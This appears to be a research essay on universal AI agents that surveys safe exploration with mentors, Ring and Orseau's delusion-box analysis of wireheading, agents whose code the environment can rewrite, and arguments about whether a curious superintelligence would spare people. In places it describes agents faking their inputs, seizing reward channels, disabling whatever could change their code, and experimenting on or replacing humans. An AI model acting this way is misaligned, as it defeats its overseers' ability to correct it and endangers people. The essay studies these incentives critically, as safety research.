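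A longer plan needs more care, because the agent may be right to ignore a distant heaven. With $\gamma=0.9$, maximal reward that begins after 44 steps is worth less than 0.01 at the start. The proof therefore lengthens the plan one step at a time. It first shows that the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often. Each time the agent has just done so, it is one step from heaven in some computable world, so the argument about the lever applies again at those moments.

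If each pull has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 pulls, a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000, and no chance of surviving infinitely many. The argument for the weak version is nearly the same, except that the shortfall in the copy has to recur regularly to affect the average.

The theorem doesn't specify when any of this will happen. Inq could need hundreds of millions of opportunities before completing a plan of ten unrewarding steps, so the agent may survive for a very long time if only a long, specific series of actions is fatal.

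### Testing the premises

The agent can't ignore the copy with the generous lever, even though it is far-fetched, because strong optimality covers every world in the class, however small its prior weight. The agent has to allow for a lever that starts to give reward at the millionth pull, even if it assigns that world a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The way to avoid this is to require good performance only in a smaller class. If the lever is fatal in every world in that class, the agent never has to pull it.

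One reader raised a similar objection in an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The reader wrote that people try new foods and meet new people, but know enough about the world to have a good idea of what will happen. The reader added that people also know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that one is only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between risking destruction and forgoing knowledge, and perhaps good policies.

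Both points seem right. The reader's argument is a good reason not to want asymptotic optimality over all computable worlds, but it doesn't refute the theorem. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah pointed out that an agent with a trustworthy model can look for things it is unsure about but confident will do no permanent harm, as a person does when ordering an unfamiliar dish. Such an agent explores safely, but it never investigates a question if finding the answer might kill it, so it gives up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

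Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a lot.

The theorem also makes AIXI's failure to explore easier to defend. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. In the discussion, Wei Dai asked why, in that case, they didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent's caution depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Such an agent weighs learning against safety, but nothing ensures that it balances them correctly.

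No Heaven is a mild assumption in most settings. The maze's dispenser gives a reward only three times in four, so no policy there has a value above 0.75. The assumption fails in the earlier example with the safe and the risky action if the risky one starts to give rewards at step 500. An agent that collects 1 at every step can't do better, so a strongly optimal agent could stop exploring. A designer could deliberately arrange this by giving the agent the maximum reward forever, but as Cohen and colleagues observe, that would effectively freeze its policy. It also wouldn't protect the existing agents BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which all try everything whether or not a heaven is within reach. BayesExp and Inq do this because they decide when to explore by how much they could learn, and a high reward does not reduce that.

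"Incapacitated" is the least precise term in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word would be odd for a chess program that has no way to destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose a huge amount of capacity to be left with no way to destroy itself. They mention that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm.

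But the formal definition of incapacitation also covers agents that have lost no abilities. Suppose the lever's fatal chance is 1/4 at the first pull, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. An agent that pulls it forever survives with probability 1/2. The chance of death per pull eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so if the lever is the only danger, destruction counts as inaccessible and the surviving agent counts as incapacitated, although it can still do everything it could before. The same is true if engineers fence off the quarry. The theorem is bleak only for worlds where serious dangers remain within the agent's reach, though the real world may well be one of them.

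### What carries over to a pure knowledge seeker

The theorem does not cover KL-KSA, which ignores reward and so would not be drawn to a heaven of endless reward. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this case, but earlier results about KL-KSA lead to a similar conclusion. Let its class contain all computable environments, with a prior of finite entropy. Suppose that it can pull a lever at infinitely many planning dates but does so only $n$ times. Its class contains a world that matches the true one except that it assigns clearly different probabilities to the result of pull $n+1$.

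If the agent never pulled the lever again, no evidence could separate these two worlds, so the ratio of their weights would never change. The weight of the true world would also stay above some positive number. Another pull would therefore always yield at least some fixed amount of information on average. But the expected gain of KL-KSA's best plan goes to zero, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. The same holds for any computable plan that fits between two planning dates. If such a plan carries a fixed risk of destruction each time, KL-KSA is eventually destroyed.

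The argument doesn't depend on the No Heaven assumption. KL-KSA avoids a trap once it is certain what lies inside, but it is never quite certain when its model class contains all computable environments.

### Mentee: letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues concluded that an agent should leave exploration to someone it can trust. Their agent, Mentee, has a mentor, who may be a person or an existing program. At most steps, Mentee maximizes expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI does. At the others, it lets the mentor choose the action. The mentor need not be an expert but must be someone who would not cause the disaster the designers fear, so if Mentee were flying a plane, its mentor would have to be a pilot.

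Mentee decides when to defer by how much it expects to learn. It holds beliefs about the mentor's policy as well as about the environment, and it counts information about either. Let $V_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. Late enough in its life, its probability of deferring is

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1} c_m\sum_{0\le k<m}\min\big(1,\ \eta V_{m,k}/m\big),\qquad c_m=\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

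The factors $c_m$ are the same numbers that Inq uses as caps. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and each of these stretches of mentoring has an expected gain of 1 bit, Mentee defers with probability 6.4 percent. If the expected gain of each stretch is 0.1 bits, the probability is 0.64 percent.

Inq calculates what it could learn from the most informative plan, while Mentee calculates what it could learn from the mentor's likely behaviour. Suppose the mentor never pulls a certain lever. Once Mentee has learned this, it no longer expects mentoring to reveal anything about the lever, and it can stop asking without ever finding out what the lever does. This keeps Mentee's exploration safe but also prevents it from being asymptotically optimal.

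Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees, each with probability 1:

- Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero.
- In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the value of the mentor's policy, and it may be higher.

The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy belong to the classes Mentee considers, that both priors have finite entropy and that the effective horizon is bounded. It closely follows the proof for Inq. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so it can't keep expecting to learn much from the mentor. When it expects to learn almost nothing, its predictions about the mentor's policy are accurate, and it would notice if its own policy were consistently worse.

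Neither guarantee protects Mentee from its own reward-seeking steps, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Mentee assigns probability 0.6 to the lever giving a reward of 1 forever and probability 0.4 to the lever destroying Mentee, while playing safe gives 0.5. Pulling the lever has an expected reward of 0.6, so Mentee pulls it, even though its mentor never would.

If this destroys Mentee, the performance guarantee still holds, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from the same history. Once the agent is destroyed, the mentor could achieve nothing either.

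### The test

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the AIXIjs software on 10×10 grids with dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each tile held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points at every later step. A blindly chosen route to a dispenser therefore crossed at least four untested tiles and had at most about a 41 percent chance of avoiding every trap.

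The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee started with $15^{100}$ possible mentor policies, one for every way of assigning a set of permitted directions to each tile, and kept separate beliefs for each tile. All agents looked six steps ahead and used 1,200 search samples per decision, twice as many as in the test of Inq. Cohen and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs.

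Mentee outperformed Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, while deferring to the mentor on only 6.7 percent of steps (± 2.5). The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor avoided the traps but did not seek reward, so Mentee could beat it by returning to the dispensers. Mentee would have done better if its probability of deferring had fallen faster, because each time the mentor led it away from a dispenser, it took a while to get back.

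The other agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge, so the comparison with them mainly shows how much that knowledge helped. The result against the mentor is more informative because it shows that an agent can learn from a safe but aimless guide and then outperform it. However, the test generously assumed that the mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps, and it did not examine what happens when the mentor makes mistakes.

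In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) describe a related agent that seeks reward only within the current episode. It hands whole episodes to a human mentor with a probability proportional to the expected information gain. They prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so here too the probability of handing over to the mentor tends to zero.

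### Making the agent's own steps safe

Later agents address the risk that Mentee leaves open. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the average over worlds with a worst case. Its agent selects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It then picks the policy whose lowest value across those worlds is highest. Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and pulling a lever is worth 0.9 in the first two but destroys the agent in the third. With a threshold of 95 percent, the agent ignores the third world and pulls the lever, but with a threshold of 98 percent it includes that world and does not pull it.

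A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so this one also has a mentor. It draws one possible world and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs, and asks the mentor for help if that policy would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent would do in its own worst case.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They also proved that, with a suitable model class and enough pessimism, the agent will with high probability never be the first to cause a given kind of event, though the mentor might be. The designers don't need to know how to define the event, but it must belong to a class of limited computational complexity that they fix in advance.

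Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply, by changing the range of rewards that the agent thinks possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds with rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards it has little left to gain and a lot to lose. Whenever its predicted value drops to $-1$ or below, it lets a mentor act. If the agent thinks that a reward of $-L$ at every future step has probability $p$, its value is at most

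$$(1-p)\times1-p\times L=1-(L+1)p$$

so with $L=999$, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to bring in the mentor. In an unprecedented situation the agent can't rule such a future out, because its class contains worlds that turn hostile at exactly that point. The same kind of improbable world that drives an asymptotically optimal agent to try everything thus makes this one hold back.

The agent explores on a fixed schedule instead of calculating information gain. At step $t$ it starts a stretch of mentoring with probability $t^{-1/3}$. At step 1,000 the probability is 10 percent, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the stretch lasts about 12 steps. At step one million the probability is 1 percent and the stretch lasts about 23 steps. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this agent's comes with a rate. Among the first $T$ steps, the expected number at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows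 only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem covers the agent's reward-seeking steps. If $L$ is large enough, those steps never trigger a given event before a mentor has done so. The required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event, so the protection works best against disasters with a simple description. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent is incomputable and that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it may never achieve something that none of its mentors could. They add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

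### Counting the trap as a failure

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to judging these agents by asymptotic optimality. They describe a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to indicate which is which. An agent that picks the wrong one still counts as asymptotically optimal. They make the same objection to earlier work with mentors, including Mentee. They instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path, so an agent that enters a trap keeps falling further behind the mentor.

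Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike those it has met before. This works only if similar situations call for similar actions, which they assume. Mentee defers to its mentor at random, with a probability that depends on how much it could learn, not on how dangerous the situation is. It may therefore let the mentor handle a harmless step and then face an unfamiliar cliff alone. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier agent, by Kosoy, that takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state, but this doesn't help when the exact state never recurs.

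Plaut and colleagues proved that their agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking both go to zero, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. The bound on total loss grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. To cut the guaranteed average loss tenfold, the agent needs about $10^4$ times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about $10^{22}$ times as many when $n = 10$.

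Help also has to remain available long enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A 99.9 percent chance at every step leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The agent can safely become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough that it could be learned if catastrophes were impossible.

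An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and can abstain from acting in others. The agent experiments only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice means when the situation is not too far from what it already knows.

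## Whether a knowledge-seeking agent can deceive itself

An agent that avoids every trap can still fail if its inputs stop reflecting the world. The best-known case is wireheading, named after an experiment in which rats neglected to eat to keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. In 2011 Ring and Orseau compared four ideal agents that could take control of their own inputs, and argued that only the knowledge seeker would not settle into doing so.

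### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers care about. Between it and the agent's senses sits the delusion box, which runs any program the agent gives it. Each action therefore has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program $d$ for the box. When the inner environment produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives

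$$o=d(o^e)$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident of this as their arguments require.

The delusion box stands for any short circuit an agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out its reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the idea to rewards alone, representing a sensor stuck at the maximum as a function that turns every true reward into 1. A wiki entry by AlexMennen (2013) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with arguing before the box was proposed that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel.

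### Three agents that use the box

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

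$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that can earn 0.75 per step honestly will cheat once it is 80 percent sure of the box.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose reaching the goal takes 20 steps, but a delusion box, which lets the agent choose its own observations, could fake success in five. Faking success 15 steps sooner is worth 2^15, or 32,768, times as much, so the agent tries the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1 in 32,768 chance of working.

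The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each correct prediction. A predictor makes roughly $\log_2 1/w$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis of prior weight $w$. If all worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1/4 and the true world has a weight of 1/4096, the agent makes about two errors before it is convinced that a box exists and about twelve before it learns the true world. It therefore discovers the box first, programs it to produce a constant stream, and makes no more errors.

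Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker to a drug user, but one who can still reason and still receives the rest of its observations. The other two agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them to the world.

### Why the knowledge seeker looks outside

Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker is the Square agent, whose utility is $-\xi(h)$, in a class of deterministic worlds. They argue in a few lines that it will not "consistently" use the box. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

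1. The agent gains knowledge only by ruling out environments.
2. A percept rules out only those environments that predicted a different percept.
3. If the agent's program ignores what comes from the inner environment, every environment with a working box predicts the same output.
4. However long the agent runs such a program, the surviving weight therefore can't fall below the combined weight of the worlds with a box.
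5. Those worlds differ in their inner environments, and looking outside would rule some of them out.
6. So the agent can learn more by looking outside than by staying in the box.

With the weights used above, the box can at best reduce the surviving weight to 1/4, which is 2 bits of knowledge. Looking outside can reduce it to 1/4096, or 12 bits.

The word "consistently" is there because of the 2 bits. The first time the agent uses the box, it learns that the box exists. It also loses nothing by running a reversible program, such as one that swaps every 0 and 1. If it has nothing left to learn outside, step 5 fails and it no longer has a reason to prefer either option.

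Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) remarks that the arguments about the three agents other than the knowledge seeker are written formally but are not complete proofs. The statement about the knowledge seeker covers only an optimal agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

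Orseau's convergence theorem makes that expectation reasonable in deterministic worlds. The learner's shortfall from the informed planner goes to zero, so it can't stay in the box forever if looking outside would always bring it some fixed amount of knowledge before the next planning date. But it may return to the box, because a class of all computable environments includes worlds in which the box breaks down at its thousandth use, or its millionth. Just as KL-KSA never stops pulling the lever, an agent of that kind would keep checking the box forever.

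### Noise

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau argued more briefly that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. This argument fails for the 2011 agent if it has access to true randomness. Orseau conceded that this agent's fixation on noise could well be called self-delusion. The agent wouldn't need the box for this, since it could turn its sensor toward a detuned television.

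According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the argument works only if the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment.

Information gain removes the need for the first condition, because KL-KSA values coin flips from the box at 0 bits, like any other noise. The data processing inequality is more general and covers every program the agent could write. Once an agent knows how the box works, passing an observation through it can preserve or destroy information about the inner environment but never add any. Take the earlier test that returns 1 with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. If the box replaces half of the results with coin flips, these probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the expected gain falls from 0.531 to 0.119 bits. The Shannon agent would value both versions of the test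 equally, because the entropy of the result is 1 bit either way.

This protection fails if the model class contains only deterministic worlds.

### Surprised by its own program

Orseau's reason also assumes that an agent knows what its own program will do. Turing (1950) called a similar assumption a fallacy in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that people deny machines can surprise us because they imagine that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once.

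If an ideal agent programs a box to print the digits of π from the trillionth onward, it can calculate the digits in advance, so it gives each correct digit a probability of 1 and learns nothing. An agent that can't do the calculation in advance might give each digit a probability of 1/10, so every digit would carry 3.32 bits of surprise.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed a measure of information for observers with limited computing time. Among all probabilistic models that run within the time limit, they pick the program that minimizes

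$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $X$ is the data. The length of the best program is the structure the observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. The other term is what still looks random to that observer.

A secure pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. If it stretches 256 bits to a million, an observer with unlimited computing power finds at most 256 bits of randomness in the output. Finzi and colleagues proved that an observer limited to fast computation finds nearly a million bits of randomness but almost no structure. This result assumes that the observer doesn't have the seed. An agent that chose the seed could run the generator itself, so the output would surprise it, as a noisy television does, only if the agent had lost the seed or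 the generator ran further than the agent could compute.

Programs that produce structure are a harder case. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple fixed rule. The models soon learned all they could from an easy rule, made no progress on one that looked random, and kept improving slowly during training on a third, rule 54. Those models had to infer the rule from examples, whereas an agent that wrote the program would know it. AlphaZero is closer to the agent's position. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, yet it learned megabytes of information by playing against itself.

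A limited agent could therefore give the box a chess program and keep learning for a very long time. I would not call what it learns fake, because it follows from the rules of chess. But the agent would have stopped learning about the inner environment, which is the outcome Ring and Orseau thought a knowledge seeker would avoid.

Scoring only beliefs about which environment is true, as KL-KSA does, does not settle the question. A Bayesian agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, but as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, a real agent could be certain which universe it is in and still be unsure of most of what follows. If its score ignores what it learns about such consequences, it gains nothing from the chess program, but it also gains nothing from a real experiment whose result it could in principle have calculated. If its score counts this learning, the box becomes attractive again.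 The standard formulas provide no basis for choosing between these options, because coherent probabilities require knowing all logical consequences, a point that *Logical Induction* (2016) traces to I. J. Good in 1950.

### Learning the same thing twice

The argument also assumes that an environment, once ruled out, stays ruled out, which requires the agent to have a perfect memory. If the agent can forget, its expected gains no longer add up to its total knowledge. For example, suppose an agent reads a one-bit message, erases its memory of it, and reads it again. If it adds up its gains from both readings, it scores 2 bits for learning 1.

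Counting knowledge at a fixed final time removes the incentive to erase the message from memory and reread it, because the agent ends up with 1 bit whether it reads the message once or a hundred times. Scoring each step by the fall in entropy also removes the incentive, because the erasure subtracts the bit that the second reading adds back. Scoring the erasure by KL divergence would instead give the agent an infinite reward for forgetting, because its restored beliefs allow an answer that the old ones had ruled out.

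The environment may also tamper with the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose record of the past is itself part of the world. An agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But an environment can let the record grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the final remaining observation, and repeat this forever. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have chosen, so it never notices that half of its steps are being deleted.

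With a trustworthy clock, the agent could detect the missing steps, but not a forged record of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still fool reward seekers and prediction seekers without limit, because their behaviour eventually becomes predictable in some worlds, but that it can fool the knowledge seeker only finitely often. If an environment could always predict the knowledge seeker's next action, there would be another environment that differed from it only after some action the agent never takes. The agent would then never tell the two apart, which would contradict Orseau's convergence theorem.

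Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they have not excluded forgeries made by systematically transforming the real record. The protection also seems to apply only to the ideal, incomputable agent, because an environment could predict a deterministic agent that runs on a real computer by running the same program.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the second half of the 2011 paper, the agent's own code is stored in the inner environment, which can read and change it. An outside device with unlimited speed still runs the code. The agent is mortal in the sense that the environment may replace its code with a program that no longer pursues its goal.

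For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the optimal reward seeker becomes equivalent to it in a simple case, where the only possible replacement for the agent's code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The box gives the reward seeker a reward of 1 while its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. Its reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility at every step, and the rest of the world matters to it only as a threat.

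The prediction seeker behaves much the same, but faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the world to stay safe, but it makes prediction errors when it gathers that information. The goal seeker's behaviour depends on its goal. It might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

The knowledge seeker also has to survive, because the simpleton learns nothing, but survival alone gives the knowledge seeker no utility. Suppose it looks ten steps ahead and can choose between a bunker, where its code is safe but there is nothing to learn, and a library, where it can learn 1 bit per step but there is a 5 percent chance before each reading that something replaces its code.

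| | Bunker | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with the box | 10 | 7.6 |
| Expected knowledge | 0 bits | 7.6 bits |

The reward seeker stays in the bunker and the knowledge seeker goes to the library. If the knowledge seeker could safely use the first step to disable whatever rewrites its code, it would do so and then read 9 bits, regardless of the consequences for anyone who wanted to be able to change it.

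Ring and Orseau's argument on this point is looser than the example. They replace the knowledge seeker with a related agent that scores a point for each surprise, and observe that this agent must be intact to be surprised, but being intact doesn't guarantee surprise. This shows that its utility differs from the survival agent's, but the two could still act alike in a world where staying alive and learning require the same actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) continues the more rigorous work on agents embedded in their worlds, and sets out to prove several commonly asserted failures for a variant of AIXI.

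### The recommendation

Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge seeker may be the best choice for building artificial general intelligence, a system with broad, humanlike abilities, because it "behaves in accordance with its design". Its designers want it to learn about the inner environment, and it does that instead of finding a shortcut. An agent that reliably pursued a useless or harmful aim would also behave in accordance with its design, and Ring and Orseau do not argue that the knowledge seeker would be helpful or considerate.

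The recommendation also needs updating, because the agent they analysed can become fixated on noise. The agent Orseau et al. introduced in 2013 is a better candidate.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake, though he was not completely sure. Hibbard's work gives a reason to doubt that it is the only one. Hibbard defines utility by the state of the world in the agent's learned model, instead of by the agent's observations. In one example, an agent observes a switch that is reset to a random position every four steps. The agent has to predict the switch's next position, and scores a point whenever its previous action matches the switch. By watching the switch, it gets three steps in four right and guesses the other, for an average of 0.875. It has no reason to overwrite its own sensor, because it would then have to guess every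 time and would average 0.5.

This approach would let designers choose goals other than knowledge, but Hibbard supports it with examples instead of a general proof. The designers must know enough about the world to specify what the agent should look for in its model. The approach also relies on the world staying unpredictable. In a deterministic world that the agent has fully learned, it no longer needs its sensors to know the state of the switch, so it has no reason to keep them accurate.

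## Whether a purely curious superintelligence would be safe for people

Ring and Orseau recommended the knowledge seeker because it pursues the goal its designers gave it without taking shortcuts. Whether people could live alongside it is a separate question, and it matters most for a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has argued that a superintelligence driven mainly by curiosity would be good for people because it would find them interesting.

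### The argument for safety

Musk has only sketched the argument. A stronger version runs as follows:

1. A purely curious agent values learning about the world and nothing else.
2. A world full of complex, partly unexplained things gives it more to learn than a barren one.
3. People are among the most informative things within its reach.
4. People keep producing new things to learn about, such as languages, theories and works of art, and they do this best when nobody interferes.
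5. Killing them would be irreversible, and the agent could never be sure what they would have taught it later.
6. The agent therefore keeps people alive and mostly leaves them alone.

The first three premises and a version of the conclusion come from Musk. The conclusion doesn't follow without premises 4 and 5, because an agent might study people briefly and then dispose of them. Premise 5 has some support from theory, since KL-KSA tends to postpone an action that would end its learning.

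The argument appeals to Musk partly because nobody has to choose a moral code for the machine. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Alexander, 2023) quotes his objection that anyone who programs morality into an AI must decide whose. Alexander sympathizes but thinks the plan would fail.

### What Musk and Schmidhuber have said

Musk made the argument in a public audio discussion in July 2023. His central claim was that "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity", and he guessed that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023).

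The company's summary, which the forum page *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces, adds a second goal, which is to minimize the error between what the AI believes and what is true. The formal theory separates these goals. An agent that only minimized its own errors would resemble the prediction-seeking agent, which does best in a world where nothing happens. Premise 2 holds for the goal of curiosity but not for the goal of truth-seeking.

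Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for people, and would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't. When xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, the announcement still gave understanding the universe as a purpose of the merged company (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Musk repeated his argument that month on the podcast Cheeky Pint, telling its host John Collison and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a curious AI would rather see humanity continue than eliminate it.

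Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity for decades, set out a theory in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) in which an agent earns reward whenever it finds a shorter description of data it already has. If it learns to store a million-bit record in 900,000 bits, it earns a reward of 100,000. The reward depends on the change in the number of bits, not the number itself, as The New Atlantis (2009) noted in a live report from one of Schmidhuber's talks.

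In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilization. After that, they would care mostly about other AIs and would move into space, where sunlight is far more plentiful. BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* records the same view, with the comparison that people are smarter than ants but have not killed them all.

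So Schmidhuber expects people to survive mainly because AIs will lose interest and go elsewhere, which is a different argument from Musk's. The comparison with animals also gives reason for worry, since people have accidentally exterminated many species, as Schmidhuber conceded to The Hindu. He doesn't present curiosity as a guarantee of safety either. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he writes that attempts to make all AIs provably friendly "seem doomed", because users will give them many different goals.

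### Experiments and recordings

According to premise 4, people are most informative when nobody interferes with them. Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually turns out badly for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a comparison group.

The formula for information gain gives the same answer, because the agent can settle some questions only by intervening. Suppose 10% of people in a town live alone, 10% are ill, and 9% are ill and live alone. Either living alone makes people ill, or illness makes people live alone. The agent gives each explanation a weight of 1/2 and can't see which condition came first.

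Both explanations fit the figures equally well, so watching the town is worth 0 bits, however long the agent watches. If the agent forces a randomly chosen person to live alone, that person will be ill with probability 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. These probabilities match the test in the earlier examples, so the experiment is worth 0.531 bits, and KL-KSA carries it out.

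The agent can always choose just to watch people, so its best plan is at least as informative as watching, and often more. Someone who thinks the agent would be safe could reply that some facts can be learned only from people who are free. That gives the agent a reason to leave some people free, but not everyone.

The agent may not need living people either. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience and study simulations. An ideal agent that had a complete scan and already knew the laws that govern people could calculate everything they would do except for noise, and KL-KSA gains 0 bits from noise. An agent with limited computing power would have to run the simulations. It might save effort by simulating only the features it was studying, as a city-building game reduces its citizens to a few traffic preferences.

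### Whether people stay interesting

In Schmidhuber's theory, interest is temporary by definition, because data stops being interesting once the agent has learned to compress it as well as it can. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, saw what happened, and went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

If KL-KSA's prior has finite entropy, its total expected information gain is finite, so people can't give it 1 bit per step, or any other fixed amount, forever. This limit holds even if, as a defender could argue from the other half of premise 4, people differ from rats in that they keep inventing things. People may go on surprising the agent, but those surprises will increasingly be noise.

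Premise 3 has a different weakness, because a superintelligence could rearrange matter. Musk compared people with planets and asteroids as they are now, but the superintelligence would compare people with the most informative thing it could build from the same atoms and energy. Alexander asks whether, after studying humans for a thousand years, it might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. If so, premises 1 to 5 don't rule out its replacing humans with them.

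Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this kind of objection with Schmidhuber after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the exchange. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI rewarded for finding simple explanations would value people because they produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could get more reward by building devices that produce complicated-looking data from a simple secret and then reveal the secret.

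Suppose such a device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like noise, and a compressor needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, a few hundred bits and a short program are enough. The agent gains nearly a million bits of compression progress and can start again with a new key. Looks (2010) raises a related caveat about Schmidhuber's measure in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credits it to Rayhawk.

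The objection is strong against compression progress but doesn't apply to KL-KSA. If every environment in the class treats the key as a series of fair coin flips, KL-KSA gains 0 bits from learning it. The agent would therefore not fill the world with such devices, though it might still fill it with instruments for observation, such as telescopes.

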